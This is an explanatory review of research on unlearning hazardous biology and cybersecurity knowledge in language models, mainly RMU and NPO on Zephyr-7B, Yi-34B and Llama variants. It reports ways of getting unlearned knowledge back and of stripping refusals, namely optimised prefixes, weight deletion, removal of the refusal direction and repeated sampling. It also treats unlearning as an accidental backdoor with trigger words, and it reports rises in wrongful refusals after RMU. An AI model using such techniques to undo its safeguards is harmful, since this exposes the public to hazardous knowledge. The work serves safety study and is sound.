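| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP | 4.43 | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Yi-34B, WMDP | 1.84 | 4.21 | 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU | 3.37 | 3.48 | 0.46 |
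| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 5.56 | 5.81 | 1.26 |
| Yi-34B, MMLU | 1.89 | 2.07 | 5.97 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the original Zephyr-7B was about as uncertain on WMDP questions as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the RMU version as someone choosing among 48. This agrees with the prediction by Dang and colleagues that RMU makes a model less confident in each token. The NPO version was almost completely certain of its next token, even though the text it produced meant nothing. (Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B, but the NPO values they print for it are identical to the original model's on every measure, which is probably a copying error.)

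A model can still write fluently after NPO. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used NPO to remove facts about historical events and public figures from the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B. Afterwards, the model often gave short, fluent, false answers. The strength of the training and the choice of data presumably matter as much as the loss function.

### Detecting unlearning from the replies

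Chen and colleagues asked whether a program could tell an unlearned model from the original by its replies. They trained a text classifier on both models' replies to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. They then tested it on replies to 355 new prompts from each benchmark and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of everyday chat prompts. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

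| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 99.4 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.9 |

On hazardous subjects, every model's replies reveal whether it has undergone RMU. On unrelated prompts, the classifier could barely tell the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from the original, so their everyday replies are similar. With Yi-34B, it was right 87.5% of the time even on everyday chat, although GPT-2's perplexity had shown no difference on MMLU. RMU must have changed the larger model's ordinary writing in a way that a casual reader might not notice.

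Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but the evidence is thin. They tested only four models, and Llama-3.1-8B was slightly easier to detect on unrelated prompts than Qwen2.5-14B, which is almost twice its size. The weight on the retain loss, which protects ordinary writing, was also lower for Yi-34B (350) than for Zephyr-7B (1,200), and this could explain why more of Yi-34B's ordinary writing changed.

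A classifier that reads activations from the end of the network did much better than one that reads text. It identified RMU with at least 98.3% accuracy across all four models and all three sets of prompts, including everyday chat, where the text classifier could not detect it in Zephyr-7B. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B's activations was also 98.9% accurate on Yi-34B's, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B's was only 52.4% accurate on Yi-34B's. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its activations, whereas a company that serves its model over the internet can keep them private.

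Using entropy and three related statistics, Chen and colleagues could also sort prompts into forgotten and unrelated subjects with more than 70% accuracy. An attacker who gets a broken reply doesn't get the answer, but can infer roughly which subject the developer wanted to remove, and so where fine-tuning might be worthwhile. A refusal would reveal something similar, though many ordinary chat models refuse such questions anyway.

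### Scoring gibberish

A detector like this only shows that two models write differently, and a fluent refusal would trigger it as easily as a row of line breaks. Counting degenerate output requires reading the replies. Peleg and colleagues use another language model to label each reply as gibberish or not, and a separate judge to decide whether it reveals the target fact. They also measure repetition in answers to 500 general prompts by the variety of word pairs and triples, and have a judge compare 100 of the unlearned model's general answers with the original model's.

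A yes-or-no judge can tell that a page of line breaks is meaningless, a case that perplexity gets wrong. But it passes every reply that isn't gibberish. If such a reply doesn't reveal the fact, it might be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or an invention, and these are very different responses to a dangerous request.

Other work uses a numerical cut-off. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compares methods for unlearning cybersecurity in Gemma 2 9B and stops a training run when cross-entropy on the retain set exceeds 3, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. Above that limit, according to the paper, output is no longer fully coherent and may consist of nonsense or one word repeated dozens of times. The rule takes little compute and makes it harder for a method to score well by damaging the model overall. But it measures only how well the model predicts harmless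 text, so an RMU model that breaks down only on hazardous prompts could pass easily.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue that testing one reply per question is not enough. Researchers often test with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Chat services usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can draw different replies. The paper's measure is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ attempts. If each attempt independently reveals the fact with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that leaks in 2% of its replies would have about a 73% chance of leaking at least once in 64 attempts.

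Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a harmless news question about the new number of a bus route, previously 666. With greedy decoding, an NPO model wrote an irrelevant sentence about debris. Of its 64 randomly sampled replies, the one that leaked the most gave the right number, 669. They treat this as leakage, and found that leakage rose sharply with the number of attempts across most methods and benchmarks, including WMDP. However, a model trained without the article also produced 669 in one of its 64 attempts, which weakens the bus example and means that some of what the measure counts must be lucky guessing. Still, a single broken reply is poor evidence that the next one will also be broken.

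Rewording a question can matter even more. Peleg and colleagues tested 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, each in many phrasings, and counted a fact as remembered if the model recalled it in response to any phrasing. After unlearning with RMU, Llama-3.2-3B revealed 4% of the facts when the question named the disaster. When the question stated the fact and asked which event it belonged to, the model answered correctly for all of them. These figures may not apply to virology, because the test used narrow historical facts and a very small model.

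### False answers and signs of uncertainty

Nothing in a fluent false answer shows the user that something has gone wrong, as a page of line breaks would. Peleg and colleagues' gradient-difference and NPO models made up damaging claims about a singer when asked about a well-known episode in her life. A model trained with JensUn, a method that teaches models to reply "No idea", instead wrote "No" and continued into the name of the band No Doubt.

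RMU models can also give confident wrong answers once something suppresses the breakdown. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found it fairly easy to construct prefixes that made the RMU version of Zephyr-7B talk normally about WMDP questions, but the answers were often incorrect and overconfident. Among 24 such prefixes, the ones that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy did not always produce the most natural text. Some prefixes probably restored much of the knowledge while the writing stayed illegible. A judge who reads only the text could therefore mistake fluent wrong answers for recovered knowledge, or illegible writing for a lack of knowledge.

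Some evidence suggests that unlearned models signal uncertainty when the test makes it easy. Reisizadeh and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. When Gu and colleagues tried the same thing with gradient ascent, a close relative of NPO, much of the effect turned out to be a preference for a particular position in the list of options. Without a similar control, the 94.2% is hard to interpret as a rise in honesty. Choosing "I don't know" from a list is also much easier than writing it unprompted, and the NPO model's written replies included gibberish.

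A model may carry a signal of uncertainty that it never expresses. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used gentle gradient ascent to make three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters less sure of easy science questions. They then trained probes on the altered models' activations to predict whether an answer would be correct. When applied to the original models on hard questions, these probes gave better-calibrated estimates than probes trained without unlearning, so the uncertainty that unlearning created must have partly resembled ordinary uncertainty. However, the study covered only school-level science, and Hager and colleagues stopped training early to keep each model close to its original. A model that has collapsed into placeholder tokens may therefore have no such signal.

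Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and the other models in these tests normally answer straight away. A reasoning model writes out its working first, which gives readers another place to look for signs that it has detected a danger. The closest equivalent in Chen and colleagues' experiments is the MMLU prompt, which asked for an analysis before the final answer. The RMU version of Yi-34B wrote a coherent analysis, but on a harmless subject, data clustering. On a hazardous question, RMU would presumably disrupt the working too, because it affects every token after the one that triggers it. A model trained to give fluent false answers could be more revealing, because it might write in its working that a request is dangerous and then invent an answer anyway.

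## Does the model still refuse?

Researchers have disagreed about whether RMU removes knowledge or is just a form of refusal that is hard to undo. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi, 2024) described the Zephyr-7B experiments in which removing RMU's added component restored coherent writing and much of the lost accuracy. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers behind WMDP was unsure whether RMU still counted as unlearning, or how to tell unlearning from "robust refusal", and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name. That term comes from a later method that extends RMU to more kinds of harmful content.

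Arditi's reply compared refusal to an implicit classifier in front of the model. The model refuses if it classifies a prompt as harmful, but it is still able to answer, so a jailbreak works by changing the classification. Unlearning and circuit breaking aim to interfere with the ability to answer, so that an attacker gains nothing by getting past the classifier. Arditi offered this as a personal way of using the terms.

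RMU doesn't fit fully on either side of this division. Like refusal as Arditi describes it, RMU depends on a topic detector, and a prompt that gets past the detector can reach much of the knowledge. But the detector disrupts the model's processing instead of making it decline, and the output is usually broken text. "Robust refusal" may describe how well RMU protects the knowledge, but it misdescribes what a user sees.

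### A copy of Zephyr-7B trained only to refuse

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compares RMU with refusal training. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions based on the hazardous papers. They then trained a copy of Zephyr-7B using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes one reply more probable relative to another. For the hazardous questions, they trained it to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer. For questions based on the retain set, they trained it to prefer the correct answer to the refusal. They tried the same techniques for recovering knowledge on this copy and on the RMU version. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in per cent. The original model scored 64.4%.

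| Technique | Trained to refuse | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| Reading the answer from the best layer | 48.2 | 31.8 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 49.0 | 53.9 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 50.7 | 64.7 |

Refusal training lowered forced-choice accuracy about as far as RMU did, because it had also made the correct answers less probable.

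Adding a prefix, deleting weights and removing directions all recovered a lot of knowledge from both models, and more from the RMU version. This supports the commenter's doubts that RMU should be called unlearning. The researchers also applied the final output step to the activations at each layer, to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. The right answer was often readable in the copy trained to refuse, while the RMU version's accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer. This fits Arditi's picture of refusal as something on top of an intact ability, but it is weaker evidence about RMU, because RMU disrupts the activations that this technique reads.

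### Zephyr-7B had no safety training

Most of the detailed work on RMU uses Zephyr-7B, which is a poor model for studying refusal. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues say that their work does not consider safety, including whether the model produces harmful output or gives illegal advice. They trained it on about 200,000 conversations generated by a version of ChatGPT, then on GPT-4-rated replies to 64,000 prompts. They filtered the conversations for helpfulness and removed some unwanted replies, including ones that began with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences".

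According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, the developers removed the alignment already present in the training data because this improved the model's score on MT-Bench. The card warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* accordingly labels the original Zephyr-7B "No Protection".

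The filtering may have missed some refusals, so the original Zephyr-7B might still decline occasionally. But it would probably have answered a dangerous question, so if an RMU version replies with line breaks instead of refusing, that is little evidence that unlearning removed a refusal. The same problem affects the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which had no chat training. Yi-34B did refuse dangerous questions before unlearning, but it was compared before and after on only one prompt in each subject. To measure how unlearning affects refusal, researchers need to start with a model that refuses reliably and test it on many requests.

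### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct

A recent AI safety course project that has not been peer-reviewed did start with such a model. The researcher took six existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method on WMDP's biology material. The RMU version came from Scale AI, and the other five came from the research group OPTML.

The researcher measured refusal with AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, mostly about crimes such as fraud, theft and hacking. The original model refused 98% of them and scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table shows results for the unlearned versions, with accuracy in per cent.

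| Method | What the training does | WMDP biology | MMLU | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Pushes activations on forget-set text towards a target vector | 28.1 | 62.5 | Fewer than the original |
| ILU-RMU | Adds a penalty to RMU, meant to stop later fine-tuning from undoing it | 34.0 | 65.3 | 98% |
| NPO | Makes forget-set text less probable, with a built-in brake | 26.8 | 54.6 | Too degenerate to score |
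| NPO-ILU | Adds the same penalty to NPO | 27.2 | 54.7 | Too degenerate to score |
| Gradient difference | Makes forget-set text less probable, without the brake | 26.4 | 24.9 | Too degenerate to interpret |
| IDK-AP | Teaches "I don't know" for forget-set questions and preserves other answers | 35.2 | 47.3 | 0% |

All six versions score between 26% and 35% on WMDP biology, but ILU-RMU refused as often as the original and IDK-AP never refused. A developer who chose between the versions by WMDP accuracy would not see this difference.

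The ILU-RMU result shows that a model can lose most of its measured biology knowledge and still refuse general harmful requests. The RMU version refused less often. The penalty in ILU-RMU might have preserved its refusals, but Scale AI and OPTML trained their models separately, so other differences in training could also explain the gap. A lower refusal rate also doesn't mean that the RMU version complied with the remaining requests. It might have failed in a different way, by answering some of them with gibberish.

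The researcher does report that the IDK-AP model complied with most of the harmful prompts. This is the most worrying result in the study, because the developers had trained the model to admit ignorance about one subject, and it stopped refusing dangerous requests about others. The answer-preserving part of the training is a plausible cause. It rewards the model for answering ordinary questions, and further training on harmless material can unintentionally weaken refusals. The model had also lost a lot of general ability, scoring 47.3% on MMLU, so the damage may not have been specific to refusal.

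A refusal rate is meaningful only if the model writes readable text. The NPO and NPO-ILU models still scored about 55% on MMLU, well above chance, but their replies were incoherent whatever the prompt. Counting those replies as failures to refuse would wrongly suggest that the models complied with dangerous requests.

### Does refusal hide the knowledge?

The course project also tested whether unlearned models keep the hazardous knowledge but refuse to use it. Researchers had earlier found a refusal direction in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this single direction in activation space stops a model from refusing. If an unlearned model fails biology questions because training has extended its refusals to biology, removing the direction should restore its answers.

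The direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is that difference rescaled to length 1, the activations $\mathbf{x}$ become

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activations lie along the refusal direction. Subtracting the component along that direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For example, with only two activations, removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6).

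A null result is informative only if the direction controls refusal, so the researcher tested each direction on AdvBench prompts that had not been used to calculate it. Only the ILU-RMU direction passed: removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0%. In the RMU version, removal reduced refusals only partly. IDK-AP refused none of the prompts even before removal, and the other three models were too degenerate to give a clear result.

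Removing the refusal direction from ILU-RMU restored no measurable biology knowledge. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points on WMDP, and removing control directions had no effect either. Unlearning had lowered the model's score by about 39 points, so refusal could account for less than 4% of that drop, at least by this test.

This kind of test could recover at least some of the knowledge. When the researcher removed the direction that separated the original model's activations from ILU-RMU's on forget-set prompts, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, closing 61% of the gap. The researcher read a small sample of replies to questions whose answers had changed and judged that only 47% contained reasoning that supported the correct answer. Even if less than half of the 23.6-point gain was real, that part would be several times larger than anything the refusal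 direction could have hidden.

This is good evidence that ILU-RMU does not work by making the model refuse biology questions, but it applies to only one version of one model. The question remains open for the other five versions, because none of them had a refusal direction that passed the validation test.

The researcher derived the direction from general harmful requests, and biology might have a refusal direction of its own. But Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions in ordinary chat models are fairly similar across categories of harm, so a general direction should capture much of any refusal about biology. A more serious limitation is that a chat model would not refuse most WMDP questions. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.2% on them with its refusals intact. The test rules out refusal as the main reason for low scores, but it does not show how ILU-RMU would reply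 to someone asking for help with a pathogen.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) examines the same question without looking for a refusal direction. It compares a model's accuracy based on its written answers with its accuracy based on the probabilities it assigns to the options. A model that withheld answers it could still identify would score much lower on its written answers. The two scores generally agreed across the unlearned models, although RMU's results varied with the answer format. This is further evidence against the idea that unlearned models know the answer and decline to write it. Both scores come from test questions, though, so the comparison has the same weakness as the refusal-direction test.

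### Refusing dangerous requests about the forgotten subject

AdvBench measures refusal in general, and few of its requests concern biology, the subject that was unlearned. The 98% for ILU-RMU therefore shows that the model still refuses requests on other subjects. It doesn't show whether the model would refuse a request about biology, where RMU disrupts the activations that a refusal would depend on.

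Refusal rates on dangerous biology or cybersecurity requests after knowledge unlearning are hard to find in the literature, and general refusal rates are a poor substitute because refusal can depend heavily on the subject. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested two ordinary chat models on 1,400 prompts from CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark. Mistral-7B refused 620 (44%) and Qwen-7B refused 700 (50%). Neither model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and some of the prompts may be less clearly harmful than AdvBench's. Even so, a researcher who assumed that a chat model refuses 98% of cybersecurity requests before unlearning could easily blame unlearning for a weakness that was already there.

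The study measures refusal on cybersecurity prompts after models unlearn their own refusals, to test whether removing refusals in one area weakens them in others. The results are useful for safety training, but the models keep their hazardous knowledge, so the study cannot show how a model responds once that knowledge is gone.

Refusal rates also depend on the format of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refuse less often when the prompt leaves out the few formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. On AdvBench, the refusal rate of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. Researchers who test an unlearned model with bare questions could therefore mistake the effect of missing formatting for damage from unlearning. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by the standard method of looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which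 would count both a page of line breaks and a full set of dangerous instructions as non-refusals.

Counting unsafe answers has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show whether the remaining answers are refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues applied RMU to general harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024). Their forget set contained harmful answers to 100 requests on subjects such as theft and bomb-making, and they tested the models on another 100 requests. Without any jailbreak, unsafe answers fell from 25% to 0% in Llama and from 67% to 2% in Mistral. A classifier decided which answers were unsafe, and it would have counted both a polite refusal and a string of meaningless tokens as safe.

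In a second test, which bears more directly on refusal, Zhang and colleagues gave the models 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama wrongly refused 4.0% of them before RMU and 11.6% afterwards, while Mistral went from 2.8% to 2.0%. Llama seems to have become more likely to refuse, even though the RMU loss contained no refusals. The figures from before RMU call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the comparison models on harmless conversations, which may have weakened their existing refusals.

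Zhang and colleagues' version of RMU also applies the forget loss only to the harmful answer, not to the request, so training pushes only the answer's activations towards the target vector. A model trained this way might process a request normally and refuse it, and produce broken text only if it begins to write a harmful answer. Li and colleagues applied the loss to research papers about viruses, so a request with the same vocabulary can disrupt the model before it has written anything. The choice of forget set could therefore decide whether the model still refuses. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they did not separate refusals from broken text.

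### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that stops refusing may still recognise that a request is harmful. Harm recognition and refusal are separate signals in ordinary chat models, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether further training affects them differently. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept harmful instructions they had not seen in training, but their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

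To measure that signal, they used the activations $h_\ell$ at the last token of the instruction and compared them at each of the model's $L$ layers with two averages, one for harmful instructions and one for harmless ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

Here cos is cosine similarity and the two μ are the averages. A positive score means the instruction looks more like the harmful group. For example, if an instruction had a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.4 to the other at every layer, its score would be 0.3, whether or not the model refused.

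This may explain the IDK-AP result. The model may still have represented the AdvBench requests as harmful but stopped acting on that signal. Its refusal rate of 0% is also consistent with the model no longer recognizing the requests as harmful. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained their models on a few hundred examples of compliance, while IDK-AP involves a different kind of training and the model's general ability fell considerably after it.

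The signal also misses many harmful instructions. When Zhao and colleagues classified every instruction with a positive score as harmful, they detected 93.9% of the harmful instructions that Llama 2 Chat 7B had accepted without a jailbreak, but only 59.3% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A low score in an unlearned Llama-3 model would therefore be weak evidence that the model had stopped recognizing harmful requests, unless the original model had scored higher on the same requests.

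Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the course project measured harm recognition in an unlearned model. The ILU-RMU and IDK-AP versions would be good models to test, since one kept its refusals and the other lost them. Requests outside biology would be easier to test because RMU is supposed to leave the activations on them almost unchanged, so a researcher could compare harm-recognition scores directly with the original model's.

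Biology requests would be harder to measure. Steering ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the harmfulness direction affected refusal most at layer 9. RMU takes effect at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, and if the Llama versions use a similar layer, their harm signal has to form from activations that RMU has already disrupted. RMU's target vector would also distort the measurement, because it would dominate both similarities and give a vaccine question nearly the same score as a request for a weapon. A researcher would have to remove the added component first and then check whether the remaining activations still separate the two. The averages should also come from biology requests, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of harm than the refusal direction does.

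## Does the model recognise danger or only vocabulary?

Researchers usually trigger an RMU model's breakdown with questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so the breakdown can look like a response to danger. To find out what triggers it, they need prompts that separate danger from subject matter, such as harmless questions about infection or hazardous questions about chemistry.

### A harmless question about bacteria

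*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* first tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B in chat, using biology questions of varying difficulty, some well meant and some not. One was "What should I do to protect myself from bacteria?"

The model started with sound advice, telling the user to wash their hands with soap and water for at least 20 seconds, especially before eating and after using the bathroom. Before the end of that first point, its grammar slipped and it recommended a "hand sananitizer". The second point opened with the word "Cover" and later said that "some parts of your journey (yourself) are allowed to walk away". After that, the model wrote little except list numbers and the word "fixed" in brackets. Its answers to questions about viruses and pathogens ended the same way, but it talked normally about harmless subjects.

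The researchers conclude that the model cannot distinguish malicious from benevolent intentions. The example shows that the model can break down without a malicious request. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents internally, because an RMU model could carry some signal of intent and still break down on every question about bacteria.

The collapse was also slower than usual. The model wrote a few usable sentences first, whereas an RMU version of the same model produced "The" and line breaks from the start when asked about influenza and an antiviral drug. This could be a sign of sensitivity to danger, but the influenza question also used much more specialised vocabulary, so either could explain the difference.

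The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which a mildly hazardous word in the question distorts the activations a little, the reply then introduces more such words, and these add to the distortion. In this case, though, the reply was about soap and hand-washing. Those words aren't dangerous, so if they increased the distortion, it was presumably because they are related to infection.

Once the disruption began, the model could not recover. When the researchers supplied the opening of a correct answer for the model to continue, its output still degenerated, however long the opening was. The problem therefore isn't a refusal to start answering.

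### The first fragment of "virulence"

The same researchers also looked for the point where the disruption begins. They used a question that starts "What dangerous outcome might occur if a virulence factor" and asks about its transfer between microbes. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of tokens in the prompt at layer 7, the last layer that RMU edits in Zephyr-7B.

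In the RMU model, the tokens from the 23rd onwards were nearly all alike, with similarities above 0.8, and very different from the first 22. The 23rd token was "vir", the first fragment of "virulence". The original model showed no such break.

The disruption started at "vir", before the model had read the rest of "virulence" or the word "microbe". The earlier word "dangerous" did not start it. This is the most direct evidence that a piece of vocabulary can be the trigger. However, it comes from a single question, and the earlier words may have contributed. After "dangerous outcome", a model has some reason to expect "vir" to begin a word related to viruses. The same fragment at the start of "virtual" might have no effect.

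Some tokens near the end of the prompt looked less like the other disrupted tokens. They belong to the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a chat, and the researchers think they stood out because they carry little meaning and are unlike ordinary words anyway. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal of ordinary chat models at the end of this formatting, so the place where a refusal would normally form may be less disrupted than the request itself. But the information about the request that reaches those tokens still comes from distorted activations.

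In another analysis, the researchers compared the RMU model's activations on WMDP questions with its activations on Wikipedia text, and a straight line could almost completely separate the two groups. This does not show that the model recognises danger, because WMDP questions also differ from Wikipedia articles in subject and format, and either difference could produce the separation.

### Virology, computer security and chemistry

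Benchmark scores allow a comparison over many more questions. The table gives Li and colleagues' results as percentages. The Zephyr-7B figures are for RMU, and the Yi-34B figures are for its forerunner, CUT. The first four rows are MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Yi-34B, original | Yi-34B, CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
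| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 50.2 |

Both models lost almost all their measurable knowledge of virology, even though the exam questions were introductory. Computer security scores fell by 20 points in Zephyr-7B and by 38 in Yi-34B. College biology scores fell much less, as did Zephyr-7B's computer science score. Yi-34B lost 15 points in computer science, so the damage spread further beyond the unlearned subjects in the larger model.

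The chemistry row is the most useful for distinguishing a response to danger from a response to subject matter. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry, and RMU left Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's chemistry questions unchanged at 45.8%. If RMU's effect depended on danger, it should have disrupted questions about chemical weapons more than exam questions about viruses, but it disrupted the virus questions more. The test is imperfect because a multiple-choice question about a chemical doesn't reveal a harmful purpose as openly as a request might, but the same is true of WMDP's biology questions, and RMU reduced accuracy on those almost to chance.

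The training also works on harmless subjects, where there is no danger for the model to recognise. Li and colleagues used CUT to make Zephyr-7B unlearn law from a collection of textbooks, and its accuracy on law questions fell from 56.7% to 22.9%. Its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they unlearned economics, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 29.0% in economics and from 45.6% to 36.8% in neighbouring econometrics. The model also lost physics, with little effect on its mathematics, although it was not much better than chance at mathematics to begin with.

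Some hazardous knowledge cannot be cleanly separated from harmless knowledge. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Botox, which doctors use to treat migraine and which also has potential as a bioweapon. A model that reacts to the word "Botox" will also fail to help a patient asking about migraine treatment. The survey describes BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that tests for this problem by inserting terms related to the forget set into questions that the model should still be able to answer.

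### One virus name in an unrelated question

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran an early test of this kind. They replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19 and a frequent term in the biology forget set. They left out 265 questions that contained "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the virus might have been a reasonable answer to some of them.

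An absurd wrong option should make a question slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher with this change. But the RMU version's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 on college biology, which brought it close to random guessing. Thaker and colleagues also tried a version of RMU with extra training to withstand disturbances in its activations, and it did worse than chance in every category they tested.

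One absurd option can do this much damage because the disruption carries over to later tokens. Even if the virus name is the last of the four options, it comes before the point where the scoring program reads the model's choice.

In their 2025 paper, Dang and colleagues repeated the test on nine unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. One of their examples is an anatomy question about a compressed facial nerve, with a virus name as option C. The table shows the accuracy of four versions in per cent. The last column shows accuracy with a remedy called random noise augmentation.

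| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | MMLU with virus name, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

NPO and DPO were each trained with two different retain losses, and the table shows the more vulnerable version of each. With the other retain loss, NPO scored 43.2% and DPO 40.8% when a virus name was present. On average, the six versions that work on the model's output did worse than the three that work on its activations.

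Training a model to refuse instead of producing gibberish evidently doesn't make it better at judging when to refuse. Dang and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" on the forget set. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions still fell to chance when one wrong option contained a virus name.

RMU dropped 9.5 points in this test, about a third of the drop Thaker and colleagues found. Dang and colleagues trained their own copy of the model, and their printed example uses "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of a real virus. Either difference might explain the gap. The side effect appears in both studies, but its size seems to depend on details of the training and the wording.

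Thaker and colleagues found a similar problem with a forget set unrelated to danger. They used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and put two of its questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A model trained with DPO replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to the whole prompt, although it could usually answer the second kind of question when it was asked alone. Methods with an explicit detector can also rely on the wrong cue. One classifier separated WMDP from MMLU questions by the word "college" in the MMLU headings.

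### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang and colleagues explain these failures by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. An attacker plants a backdoor by mixing poisoned examples into the training data, and in RMU the forget-set texts serve as the poisoned examples. Because nobody chooses a trigger, anything those texts have in common can become one, including the names of viruses. The retain set serves as the clean data, but it rarely contains virus names in harmless sentences, so training does little to break the association.

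Their mathematical argument assumes that a forget-set word in a harmless prompt shifts the activations by a small random amount $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, with variance η in every direction. If $\mathbf{J}$ describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations, the output shifts by approximately

$$\Delta\approx\mathbf{J}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{0},\;\eta\,\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\big)$$

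A larger η therefore makes the output more erratic. Dang and colleagues expect η to grow with the length of the target vector, which fits their finding that a longer target vector makes RMU models more vulnerable. Their assumption that the shift is small and random is harder to reconcile with the "virulence" example, where one fragment made all the later tokens look alike, as a large shift in a fixed direction would. The comparison with backdoors is convincing without this assumption, since an ordinary backdoor also has a fixed target.

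The remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain loss. At each training step it adds fresh random noise $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activations that the model is supposed to reproduce on retain-set text. For RMU, the loss on a token $t$ becomes

$$\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-\big(M_{\text{frozen}}(t)+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\nu\mathbf{I})$$

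where ν sets the amount of noise. Dang and colleagues describe the effect as blurring the boundary around the trigger words. With the remedy, Adaptive RMU regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the virus name, and RMU regained 5 of its 12.5 points compared with the original model. WMDP accuracy rose by between 0.5 and 3.3 points across the nine versions, so the hazardous knowledge stayed mostly out of reach.

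The reason the remedy works is less clear. Averaged over the noise, the squared loss for RMU equals the old loss plus a constant, so the noise doesn't change the goal of training. Any benefit has to come from the randomness it adds to individual training steps. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, each gave RMU slightly less than half the improvement that noise did, though they often failed with other methods. The theoretical guarantee is also modest, because Dang and colleagues' formula for the probability that the treated model will resist the effect of a trigger word can't exceed one half.

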